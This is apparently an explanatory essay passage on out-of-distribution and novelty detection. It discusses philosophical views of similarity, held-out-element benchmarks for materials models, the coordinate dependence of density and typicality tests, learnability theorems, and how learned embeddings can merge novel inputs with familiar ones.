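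The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count for three objects in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that counting shared properties can't measure similarity if all properties count equally, so we have to count only the important ones or weight them by importance. But importance is "a highly volatile matter" that varies with context and interest. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and ownership. Once we specify the respect in which two bags are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing, because calling them similar in weight just means that they weigh about the same. On this view, "near the training data" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which respects count.

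### What natural selection can justify

W. V. Quine accepted that logic does not determine which similarities are the right ones, but thought that natural selection had helped us find useful ones. His essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) appeared before Goodman's "Seven Strictures" and responds to Goodman's earlier puzzle about why some predicates support predictions and others do not. Roughly, Quine argues that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and expect similar things to behave similarly. Ancestors whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before having children. If that sense is inherited, later generations should have one that fits their environment fairly well.

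This explains how a sense of similarity could be reliable even though logic treats all predicates alike. Quine was not troubled by the objection that he was using induction to justify induction, because he did not think philosophy had to be independent of science.

The argument supports our sense of similarity only for tasks like those on which selection acted. Our ancestors had to find food and avoid predators, but they did not have to predict the drag on a wing or the binding strength of a protein. Even with food, the sense is far from perfect, since deadly mushrooms can look like edible ones. Quine himself noted that colour is prominent in our sense of similarity but unimportant in much of science. He also noted that the marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, although zoologists classify it with the kangaroo.

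A way of judging similarity therefore needs new evidence that it works when it is used for a new purpose. Training a learned embedding favours features that help with the training task and may drop others. This gives us some reason to trust the embedding on that task, but much less on a different one.

### Elements the model has never seen

In materials science, researchers can remove a whole chemical element from the training data and test whether a model still predicts its compounds correctly. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests. The figures here come from the preprint, and a journal version with the same main conclusions followed in 2025. Each test held out one group of materials, such as every compound containing magnesium or every cubic crystal, and models had to predict the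 group's formation energies, the energy changes when the compounds form from their elements. The team used three databases of 76,000 to about 1 million entries, and models ranging from decision trees to a language model.

The models mostly did well even on elements absent from their training data. The team measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the group's average. On the largest set of element tests that the preprint describes in detail, a graph neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and boosted decision trees did so for 68%. Most of the failures involved nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

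To explain this pattern, Li and colleagues distinguish two senses of OOD. A test set is *statistically* OOD if the distribution of at least one attribute differs from that of the training set. It is *representationally* OOD if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation space. Every held-out group was statistically OOD by construction. To check whether the groups were also representationally OOD, the team used UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, and estimated how densely the training data covered each test material's location. They counted a material as covered if this density was above 0.001.

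| Held-out group | Database | Representation | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium compounds | JARVIS | ALIGNN embedding | 76% |
| Oxygen compounds | JARVIS | ALIGNN embedding | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | OQMD | ALIGNN embedding | 13% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | ALIGNN embedding | 92% |
| Materials with an element from the fifth period | Materials Project | Hand-designed descriptors | 93% |

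Li and colleagues regard success on materials with five or more elements as interpolation, since the training data cover 92% of these materials. Other researchers had taken it as a sign that large models develop new abilities. Coverage also predicted errors within a single held-out group. R² was close to 0 for the 87% of oxygen compounds outside the covered region, but above 0.9 for some of those inside. Individual materials still often had larger or smaller errors than their density would suggest.

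Adding more data of the same kind did not reliably help with materials outside the region. For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to 1 million hydrogen-free materials. Adding different materials may help more. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, built a database of electro-optic materials, whose refractive index changes in an electric field. As the database grew from 10 to 22 materials, the model went from beating a simple average on 1 of 4 held-out materials to beating it on 9 of 13. These numbers are small, and Datta notes that the comparison was not controlled.

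### One-hot codes and chemical attributes

Whether an element missing from the training set is new to a model depends heavily on how the input represents elements. A one-hot code gives each element its own feature, which is 1 for that element and 0 for the others. Any two elements are then √2 apart, so sodium is no closer to potassium than to fluorine. This is a simple case of Watanabe's result. If magnesium is missing from the training set, its feature is always 0 there, so the data provide no information about that feature's weight, just as the steel forks provided none about the weight on density.

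If we describe elements by attributes such as electronegativity, period and group, the model can use their similarities. Magnesium is in the same group as beryllium and calcium and has an electronegativity between theirs, so it lies among elements in the training data. *ElemNet*, which presents a network that takes only a material's elemental composition as input, gives the example of making a prediction for titanium dioxide without any training examples that contain both titanium and oxygen. Physical features would still show that the compound's charges balance, whereas a list of elements alone puts it in a region of feature space with no training data.

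The language model that Li and colleagues tested did well on ordinary test data but was the least accurate in most of the tests that held out an element. They suggest that this is because it treats element symbols as separate tokens, much like one-hot codes, but the models also differed in other ways. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) compares the encodings more directly and finds that physical attributes give significantly better OOD performance than one-hot codes, especially when the training set is small.

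Good attributes can work with very little data. Li and colleagues used about 1,200 structures made from the six elements from chromium to copper, and held out one element at a time. R² on the held-out elements was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test data.

But the attributes that make most new elements resemble familiar ones can miss what sets others apart. Oxygen and sulphur are in the same group, yet ALIGNN did badly on oxygen, while its R² was above 0.96 when the team held out sulphur. No attribute the team examined fully explained which elements were difficult. They traced the errors on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to chemical composition rather than to crystal structure.

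Standard categories can also make test crystals seem more novel than they are. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, which belongs to a different symmetry class, so removing every cubic crystal from the training set may leave many that are almost the same as those removed. When the team held out whole symmetry classes known as space groups, ALIGNN's R² stayed above 0.95 every time. Comparing whole crystals has a similar problem. According to *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), crystals that differ as a whole may still contain similar arrangements of neighbouring atoms, which the networks can exploit. The paper proposes choosing test groups by these local arrangements instead.

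### Judging coverage from a two-dimensional map

The weakest part of the materials study is its use of a two-dimensional map to decide what the training data cover. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, so if 80 elements are equally far apart in the original representation, any flat map has to put some of them closer together than others. UMAP also tends to even out differences in density, so a sparse region of the original space can look well covered. Coverage did predict errors, which is evidence that the maps kept some useful information, but not that 76% or 92% would be the right figure in the original space.

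The usual check on such a map is to correlate its distances with the original distances over all pairs of points. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) notes that only a tiny share of those pairs are close together, because of distance concentration, so it also computes the correlation among the closest pairs alone. This second correlation is more relevant to a coverage test, since a map could preserve large distances well and still give a candidate the wrong neighbours. Two-dimensional maps are still used to choose test sets. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026), for example, describes using t-SNE to reduce 1,024 features to two in order to find structurally unusual materials.

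*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark of 15 novelty detectors on graph networks for materials, works directly with the embeddings. It measures each detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random material from the held-out group as more unusual than a random one from the training distribution, so 0.5 is chance. Across 264 combinations of network, property and held-out group, the best detector averaged 0.531. A density estimate of a similar kind to the one in the earlier study, but without the map, averaged 0.518.

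These results do not directly contradict the earlier study, which used different properties, datasets and held-out groups. If most held-out materials lie among the training data, as Li and colleagues found for many groups, a detector should have trouble telling the two apart. In 111 of the 264 cases, the network's predictions were no worse on the held-out group than on ordinary test materials. In the other 153, the best detector's AUROC tended to be higher when the network did worse on the held-out group, rising by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error ratio. This trend explained 45% of the variation between cases, so some large increases in error still went undetected.

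## Probability density and typicality change with the coordinates

Some novelty detectors estimate a probability density instead of measuring distances. Density is probability per unit of volume. If the next example has a 5% chance of falling in an interval of width 0.1, the average density there is 0.5. The volume, and therefore the density, depends on which numbers we use to describe the object. A cautious search can reject every candidate whose density is below some threshold, usually one that would also reject a small share of genuine examples, such as 5%. This seems better founded than using a distance, because the distribution already includes the correlations between features.

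Let z = f(x) be a second description of the same objects, where f is smooth and invertible. The change-of-variables formula relates the two densities:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches small volumes there. With a single feature, this factor is |f′(x)|. Density falls where f spreads the objects out and rises where f crowds them together. An affine map, such as a change from millimetres to centimetres, stretches all regions equally, so it preserves the ranking of objects by density, but a curved map can change it.

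Suppose a factory makes cubes with edge lengths uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 cm. The edge length a has density 1/2 throughout this range. The volume a³ changes with a at a rate of 3a², and dividing 1/2 by this rate gives the volume's density, 1/(6a²). The number of cubes that fit along a centimetre of shelf is 1/a, which changes at a rate of magnitude 1/a², so its density is a²/2.

| Description | Density for the smallest cubes | Density for the largest cubes | Edges of the least dense 5% |
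|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, a | 0.5 | 0.5 | All cubes equally dense |
| Volume, a³ | 0.167 | 0.019 | 2.9 to 3 cm |
| Cubes per centimetre, 1/a | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 to 1.1 cm |

When the cubes are measured by volume, the probability density is nine times as high for the smallest cubes as for the largest. The clerk's measure reverses that ratio. A search that avoids the 5% of cubes with the lowest density will therefore avoid the largest cubes if it uses volume, and the smallest if it uses the clerk's measure. More data won't remove this difference, because we have assumed that the distribution is known exactly.

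### Typical sets

Even in fixed coordinates, the region of highest density can contain almost no samples. A standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but there is very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r^(d−1), while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r = √(d−1), and in high dimensions almost all samples are at a distance close to √d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, nearly every sample is between 53 and 58 units from the centre, even though the density at the centre is about 10^667 times as high as at distance √d.

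The *typical set* leaves out such points. For a single point, the condition is

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε, where H = −E[log p(X)].

H is the differential entropy, so the condition requires the log-density at x to be within ε of its average under the distribution. For the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d. Information theorists originally defined typical sets for sequences of N independent draws, using the average log-density of the draws instead of log p(x). As N grows, the probability that a sequence is typical tends to 1.

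The idea entered novelty detection after density models failed to flag unfamiliar images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow, an image model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its training data. Glow is a normalising flow, a model that maps images invertibly to Gaussian codes and computes their densities with the change-of-variables formula. Yet its samples never looked like house numbers. Similarly, a model of clothing pictures gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated.

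Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house-number images had high density but weren't typical, like the centre of the Gaussian. Their test compares the average log-density of one or more new images with the average over the training set. It rejects the new images if the difference in either direction exceeds a threshold, which is set by resampling held-out images. The test succeeded in several cases where a density threshold had failed, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one model to another. It also can't detect outliers from a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's.

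Typicality also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the cubes by volume, a cube with an edge of 1.91 cm has the average log-density, because the average of log a is 0.648. The smallest cubes have the log-density furthest from that average, so the least typical 5% have edges of 1 to 1.1 cm. These cubes also have the highest probability density. If we describe the cubes by edge length, they are all perfectly typical. If we describe them by e^a, half of the least typical 5% have edges of 1 to 1.05 cm and the other half have edges of 2.95 to 3 cm.

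### What a perfect density model leaves open

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into a general argument. Whether a picture shows a cat doesn't depend on the file format, so a perfect classifier for one format gives a perfect classifier for any other format that contains the same information. They propose the same principle for novelty detection: given unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, whether an object counts as novel should not change under any continuous invertible change of representation.

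The principle allows the representation to matter when data are limited, since a good one makes learning easier, but requires this influence to disappear once there is nothing left to learn. Density thresholds and typicality tests violate the principle because they depend on the coordinates even when the density is known perfectly. One can reject the principle and say that some coordinates are the right ones for judging novelty, but then one has to defend that choice, just as one has to defend a choice of weights given Watanabe's theorem.

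For any strictly positive density on a convex region, an invertible change of coordinates can make the data uniform on a cube. It replaces the first feature with its percentile, the second with its percentile among objects with the same first feature, and so on. All objects then have the same density, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can distinguish between them.

Le Lan and Dinh's first proposition goes further. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is a continuous invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every object x is exactly s(x). The construction leaves all the features as they are except the last, which becomes

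z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt,

where the integral runs from a fixed starting point to x_D. The map stretches volumes by p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. For the cubes, choosing s = 1/(6a²) makes the integrand 3t², and the new coordinate is the volume a³, up to a constant. The score need not integrate to 1 over the old coordinates, because the map can also change how much room the objects take up.

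Someone who wants to defeat a density detector could use this recipe to give a chosen group of normal objects a density of 0.1 and everything else, including the true outliers, a density of 1. If the group contains less than half the probability, both tests will flag the normal group as outliers. Even if the representation contains only features that matter for the task, each with a clear meaning, rescaling each feature separately can still change the ranking.

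Many generative models encode objects so that the codes follow a standard Gaussian, but fixing the distribution in this way doesn't guarantee that unusual objects get codes in the outer parts either. According to the second proposition, for any two points in two or more dimensions there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first transforms the data to be uniform, then rotates the inside of a ball centred on the midpoint between the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the distance of the two points, and the angle shrinks to zero at the edge of the ball. This rotation preserves volume, so the data remain uniform, but the two points have changed places. Undoing the first step then restores the original distribution.

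For a two-dimensional Gaussian, such a map can swap the object at the centre with one 4 standard deviations away, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. The overall distribution of the codes stays the same. Kumar and Levine's search, which rejects candidates with improbable codes, therefore relies on the network having assigned improbable codes to the unreliable candidates, which the right overall distribution doesn't guarantee.

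Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel values. They generate a picture of 15,625 pixels, each with three colour values. Almost all are near-black, spread evenly over a cube of side 10, with volume 1,000. A few are white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and each of these two groups fills a cube of volume 1. The white and near-black pixels are supposed to have equal density, which requires the share of white pixels to be 1/1001, or about 16 pixels. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* gives this share as 1001⁻³ in its published version, but that must be a slip, because the picture would then almost certainly contain no white pixels.

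With that correction, white and near-black both have a density of about 0.001, and dark grey has a density of 0.0001. Density and typicality tests flag only the grey pixels, but people see white specks on black because they count dark grey as a kind of black. The example is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because the grey pixels really are the rarest, with one or two expected compared with 16 white ones.

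Le Lan and Dinh argue that people seldom choose coordinates with detection in mind. Cameras, film and image formats were designed for other purposes, and each transforms what it records. For example, image files usually store roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, since this suits human vision. It is also reasonable to describe a picture by the light intensity itself. If a picture has 3,072 values and a darker copy has every stored value halved, switching both to light intensity raises the density of the copy relative to the original by a factor of 2^(1.2 × 3072), or about 10^1110, although the pictures are unchanged.

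### Probabilities, ratios and description lengths

Probabilities don't change with the coordinates. The chance that a cube has an edge between 2.9 and 3 cm is 5% however we describe the cube. But to use probabilities we have to divide the objects into groups, and whether an object counts as rare depends on the group we put it in. For example, dark grey pixels are rare if we give them their own group, but common if we group them with other "nearly black" pixels.

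The same choice arises with text, which is discrete and so has probabilities rather than densities. Suppose a language model gives one answer with probability 50%, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and a different answer with probability 1%, always in the same words. Each wording of the common answer has a probability of 0.05%, so a detector that scores exact wordings by probability will score the rare answer 20 times as high. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of tokens, the units into which a model splits text, and even the choice of language as similar sources of arbitrariness.

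Using a ratio of densities also avoids dependence on the coordinates. If p is the density of the training distribution and q that of a background distribution, a change of coordinates divides both by the same |det J(x)|, so p(x)/q(x) stays the same. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of such a ratio, is invariant for the same reason. A low ratio raises the probability that the object came from the background distribution.

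To use the ratio, we have to specify the background distribution. Suppose cubes sometimes get mixed in from another factory, whose volumes are uniform between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres. The ratio is then 13/(3a²), whether we calculate it from edges or from volumes, and the largest cubes are the most suspicious. If the other factory's cubes are instead uniform in 1/a, the ratio is a²/3 and the smallest cubes are the most suspicious. A plain density threshold is the special case in which the background is uniform in the coordinates we are using. The ratio still depends on an assumption, but we now have to decide where unusual objects come from instead of which coordinates to use, and that may be easier.

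Researchers have used backgrounds including distorted copies of the training data, the distribution implied by an image compressor, and a large collection of general images. Some of these reintroduce the dependence on coordinates. For example, if we make the distorted copies by adding noise to pixel values, the background depends on how the pixels record brightness.

Algorithmic information theory offers a background that nearly avoids such choices. Let each object be a string of bits, let P be a known distribution over strings, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when given P. The *randomness deficiency* of x is

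−log₂ P(x) − K(x).

Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^−1000, so probability alone can't distinguish a thousand heads from any other result. But a program of a few dozen bits can print a thousand heads, so its deficiency is over 900 bits, whereas for most sequences the deficiency is close to zero. The chance that a sample from P has a deficiency of at least k bits is at most 2^−k. The deficiency again provides a kind of ratio test, with a background that gives each string x a weight of 2^−K(x) and so favours simple strings.

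Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, and so does any computable, invertible change in the encoding of the objects. However, no algorithm can compute K(x). One can find a short program for an object, but one can't in general prove that no shorter program exists. The constant can also be too large to ignore. If six-tined forks are one in a thousand, the sixth tine adds about 10 bits to −log₂ P(x) and a few bits to K(x), so the gap between them grows by less than 10 bits. A constant of several hundred bits is small compared with the size of a photograph but would be much larger than this change.

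Sabeti and Høst-Madsen proposed a practical measure related to this one, which treats data as atypical when they can be described in fewer bits than expected under the model. Nalisnick and colleagues note that their measure relies on strong assumptions about the form of the distribution and can be extended to deep models only with drastic approximations.

### Is the density to blame, or the model?

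Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, agree that a detector must rely on some assumption about the outliers. They prove that for essentially any detector there are other distributions against which it does no better than chance, even when the training distribution is known exactly. A detector gives each object a single score, and many objects share the same score. A second distribution can spread its probability differently among objects with the same score while keeping the overall distribution of scores the same. The detector will then flag objects from the two distributions equally often.

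One example uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and a detector based on its density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. An alternative distribution moves every sample to the diagonal line through the centre, at the same distance as before. Gaussian samples essentially never fall on that line, but the detector can't distinguish them from the moved samples. The typicality test also fails because it too uses only the density.

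Any detector that is good at detecting some alternatives is therefore worse at detecting others. Detectors can still be useful, since most of the alternatives in the proof may never occur naturally. But a search can produce candidates that don't occur naturally, and a detector that works on a benchmark of house numbers may not work on those.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the typical set deserves its special status. For 100 independent binary digits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is not typical, but it is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, so being small and probable is no reason to prefer the typical set.

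Most people would still be suspicious of 100 ones. A plausible reason is that they can imagine a broken machine that outputs only ones, but not one that outputs a particular jumble of 75 ones and 25 zeros. The typicality test flags 100 ones as atypical, but a ratio test with the broken machine as its background would explain the suspicion.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with both other groups about the house numbers. They think the support of CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, since they would not expect even an infinite sample from that source to include one. The true density of a house number is then zero. It stays zero under any continuous invertible change of coordinates, so no such change can give a house number a higher density than a genuine example. On this view, a perfect density model would have detected the house numbers, and Glow failed because it estimated the density inaccurately.

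Even a small error can make a model rank every outlier above every genuine image. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and 10,000 outlier images have probability zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the million to the outliers, each outlier gets a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than each genuine image has left. The average log-probability of genuine images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by only 0.0001. Such a model would look almost perfect on held-out data and would hardly ever generate an outlier. This could apply to images of house numbers, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

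Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the training data don't determine the densities a model gives to outliers. They trained another kind of image model, PixelCNN++, with an added penalty on the densities of outlier images, and it learned to give those images low densities without becoming worse on genuine ones. So a model of the same kind can avoid giving outliers high densities, although ordinary training doesn't teach it to. The penalty requires examples of the outliers, which aren't available in advance for inputs that a search will find.

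Le Lan and Dinh answer that the supports may not be disjoint, because Gaussian noise in the pixel values would make them overlap, as with the fork gauge. In general, nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support. They also point out that intuition about high-dimensional densities has been wrong before, as it was about the Gaussian shell. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of disjoint supports "untestable".

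The two papers are compatible on the mathematics. If the data and the outliers have disjoint supports, it is enough to know where the density is zero, and the coordinates don't matter. If the supports overlap, ranking by density depends on the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues tested the overlapping case by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so its density was known exactly, and briefly training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The true density detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96, while the cruder second model reached 0.98. They regard this as a reason to doubt that real outliers overlap with the data, but the result would also be expected if density were the wrong quantity to rank by. Their diagnosis also suggests that detection should improve as models improve, but work from 2025 indicates that it can get worse with better generative models.

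The exact zeros are of little use in a search. Deep density models assign positive density to the entire input space, so a detector has to rank small positive numbers, and that ranking depends on the coordinates. The candidates worth worrying about may also well be in the support, like the rare six-tined fork.

### What a learner can find out from examples alone

Even if the supports are disjoint, a learner must still find the boundary from a finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when this is possible. Their learner sees only examples from the training distribution, then has to classify objects from a mixture in which a share α are outliers. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever the unknown distribution. It is *non-uniformly*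 learnable if the learner eventually reaches that accuracy but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution, with no upper limit that covers all cases.

Disjoint supports are not enough to meet either standard. A finite sample doesn't determine the support, so a learner that accepts unseen objects may accept outliers, while one that rejects all unseen objects will reject genuine ones. No method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in all cases, where α is the fraction of objects that are outliers. If α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting everything has an error of 10%.

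Further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between the supports | Yes | If the training support has a known maximum diameter |
| A known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change | Yes | If the training support has a known maximum diameter |
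| A convex training support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A convex training support and a distribution that has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

If the gap τ is known, the learner can estimate the support as before, with balls around the training examples, and set their radius to τ because no ball of that radius can contain an outlier. The balls cover more of the training distribution as examples accumulate. If the support is convex, the learner can instead accept the convex hull of its examples, which also never contains an outlier but may miss nearly all of the distribution. For example, if 99% of the probability is spread along the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample covers at most 1% of the distribution, because almost every new point on the edge is outside the hull.

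Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, no number of examples fixed in advance is enough if the possible supports are so varied that, for arbitrarily large sets of points, any division into inliers and outliers could be correct, and if probability can be distributed in any way within each support. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

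A learnable problem can still require an impractical number of examples in high dimensions. If the training distribution is uniform in a 100-dimensional ball whose radius is twice the gap, a ball around one example with radius equal to the gap covers at most 2^−100 of the volume, so covering half the volume takes at least 6 × 10^29 examples. Covering data that lie near a low-dimensional surface takes far fewer.

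The assumptions that make detection learnable also depend on the representation. A curved change of coordinates can shrink a gap below τ, make a smooth density change abruptly or make a convex support non-convex. Every continuous invertible change preserves disjointness, but disjointness alone is not enough to make detection learnable. The theorems assume coordinates in which the outliers are far away, the densities are smooth or the support is convex, and they do not specify how to find them.

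Garov and Chaudhuri note that such separation between training data and outliers generally appears in the representation space of a suitably trained neural network. But a network can discard information as well as distort the coordinates, so it can map two different objects to the same point, leaving no gap between them.

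## How a learned embedding can hide what is new about a candidate

If the embedding maps a candidate and a training example to the same point, no test that uses only the embedding can tell them apart, even if the test is a second network trained on a million labelled outliers. Scores from the network's later layers, such as its confidence in its answer, have the same limitation because they are functions of the embedding.

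An embedding seldom maps two objects to exactly the same point, but mapping them close together causes a similar problem. If the embeddings φ(x) and φ(x′) are a distance δ apart and the test's result changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two results differ by at most Lδ.

For whole populations, the *total variation distance* limits how well a detector can separate outliers from familiar objects. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of points. The share of outliers that a detector flags can exceed the share of familiar objects it flags by at most this distance, and applying φ can shrink the distance but never increase it. Suppose all the training forks have three to five tines and all the outliers have six. The distance between the two populations is then 1, its maximum, and counting tines separates them perfectly. If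 the embedding drops the tine count and the forks are otherwise alike, the distance between the embedded populations is 0, and every detector that uses only the embeddings flags both populations equally often.

Some fibres, or sets of inputs that share an embedding, are unavoidable because any continuous map from the 3,072 values of a small colour image to the 512 activations of a ResNet-18 must send some different inputs to the same point. Merging inputs can also be useful, since two photographs of one fork under different lamps should count as equally familiar. A fibre is a blind spot only if its members differ in a relevant dimension.

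### Why training merges different objects

Suppose a network learns to tell steel forks from wooden ones. Recording the number of tines in its last layer wouldn't reduce its error, so the task alone would leave it to chance whether the layer records that number. But training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks any weight that doesn't help to reduce the error.

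Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, analyze a linear network with input x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is everything else, independent of the class. The embedding is Ax for some matrix A. They argue that with weight decay the best A ignores every direction perpendicular to a, so a shift in any of those directions, however large, leaves the embedding unchanged.

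Their argument also needs variation along a to be unrelated to variation across it. Suppose steel forks are heavier than wooden ones, but longer forks of either material are also heavier. Length alone gives no information about the material, but a network will classify the material more accurately if it uses length to correct the weight, so training will tend to preserve length. An embedding can therefore contain features that aren't obviously relevant to its task, but only as far as they help with it.

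Deep classifiers can merge objects more drastically. Late in training, many approach a state called *neural collapse*, in which the embeddings of each class converge on a single point. With C classes, these points span only C − 1 dimensions, however large the layer is. Engineers often encourage some of this merging, for example by training on recoloured copies of each image so that the network learns to ignore colour.

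*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theorem about networks trained on a single *domain*, such as images from one kind of microscope. If training compresses the embedding as far as possible while preserving the information about the class, the embedding keeps no information about the domain. The paper acknowledges that full compression may not occur in practice, and uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to extend the argument to partial compression. The loss would be hard to confirm from the training data alone, because a feature that never varies there shares no information with any representation, even if the network would respond to a change in it.

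### Aeroplanes, cats, trucks and then dogs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much this matters for novelty detection. The main detector they applied to embeddings uses the Mahalanobis distance. It first computes the average embedding μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how embeddings scatter around their class averages. The novelty of x is its distance to the nearest class:

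ν(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of squared deviations along the principal directions of the covariance matrix Σ, each divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the sum if the standard deviation is 10, and 100 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then gave it images of dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. We would expect this if the network had learnt to recognise cats by features that most dogs share but no aeroplane or truck has. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

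An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the dogs and cats share fibres. The overlap appears in a plot of just two directions of the embedding, and another test on the same embedding might have separated them.

### Missing information or badly weighted information?

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to find out how much a better test could achieve. It learns from the embeddings of both familiar images and outliers. A real detector would have no outliers to train on. They used four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species).

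They attribute the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, to *indistinguishable features* and call it irreducible. If the oracle succeeds where the Mahalanobis detector fails, the embedding contains the necessary information, and the detector may be giving too much weight to *irrelevant features*.

The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier isn't always the best test. Suppose an embedding has one dimension, with familiar images near 0 and outliers near −5 and +5. No linear classifier can separate the outliers from the familiar images, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle's error may therefore overestimate how much information is missing.

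To measure the effect of irrelevant features, the team ran principal component analysis on the familiar and outlying embeddings together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it removed nearly all the error that the oracle could avoid. The irrelevant features had caused the same problem as in the example of one unusual coordinate among 10,000 ordinary ones.

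Choosing the components requires examples of the outliers, and components chosen for one kind of outlier can make another kind harder to detect. In one of the transformers, the 32 components that best revealed ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The familiar images alone therefore don't determine which components will help detect a new kind of outlier.

The error fell slowly as models got larger. The team compared twelve models, up to the largest version of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels on an internet-scale collection of images. With that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5%, and the best of six practical detectors did worse. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so newer models may have lower error.

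Detection improved sharply when a model's pretraining data had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. The outliers were outside the final task's 1,000 classes, but during pretraining the network had already learnt features that separated them.

One could also train a network on examples of outliers. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class, "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. The extra class made the network learn features that distinguish cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines, but not the features that distinguish hamsters from porcupines.

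### Better density models can be worse detectors

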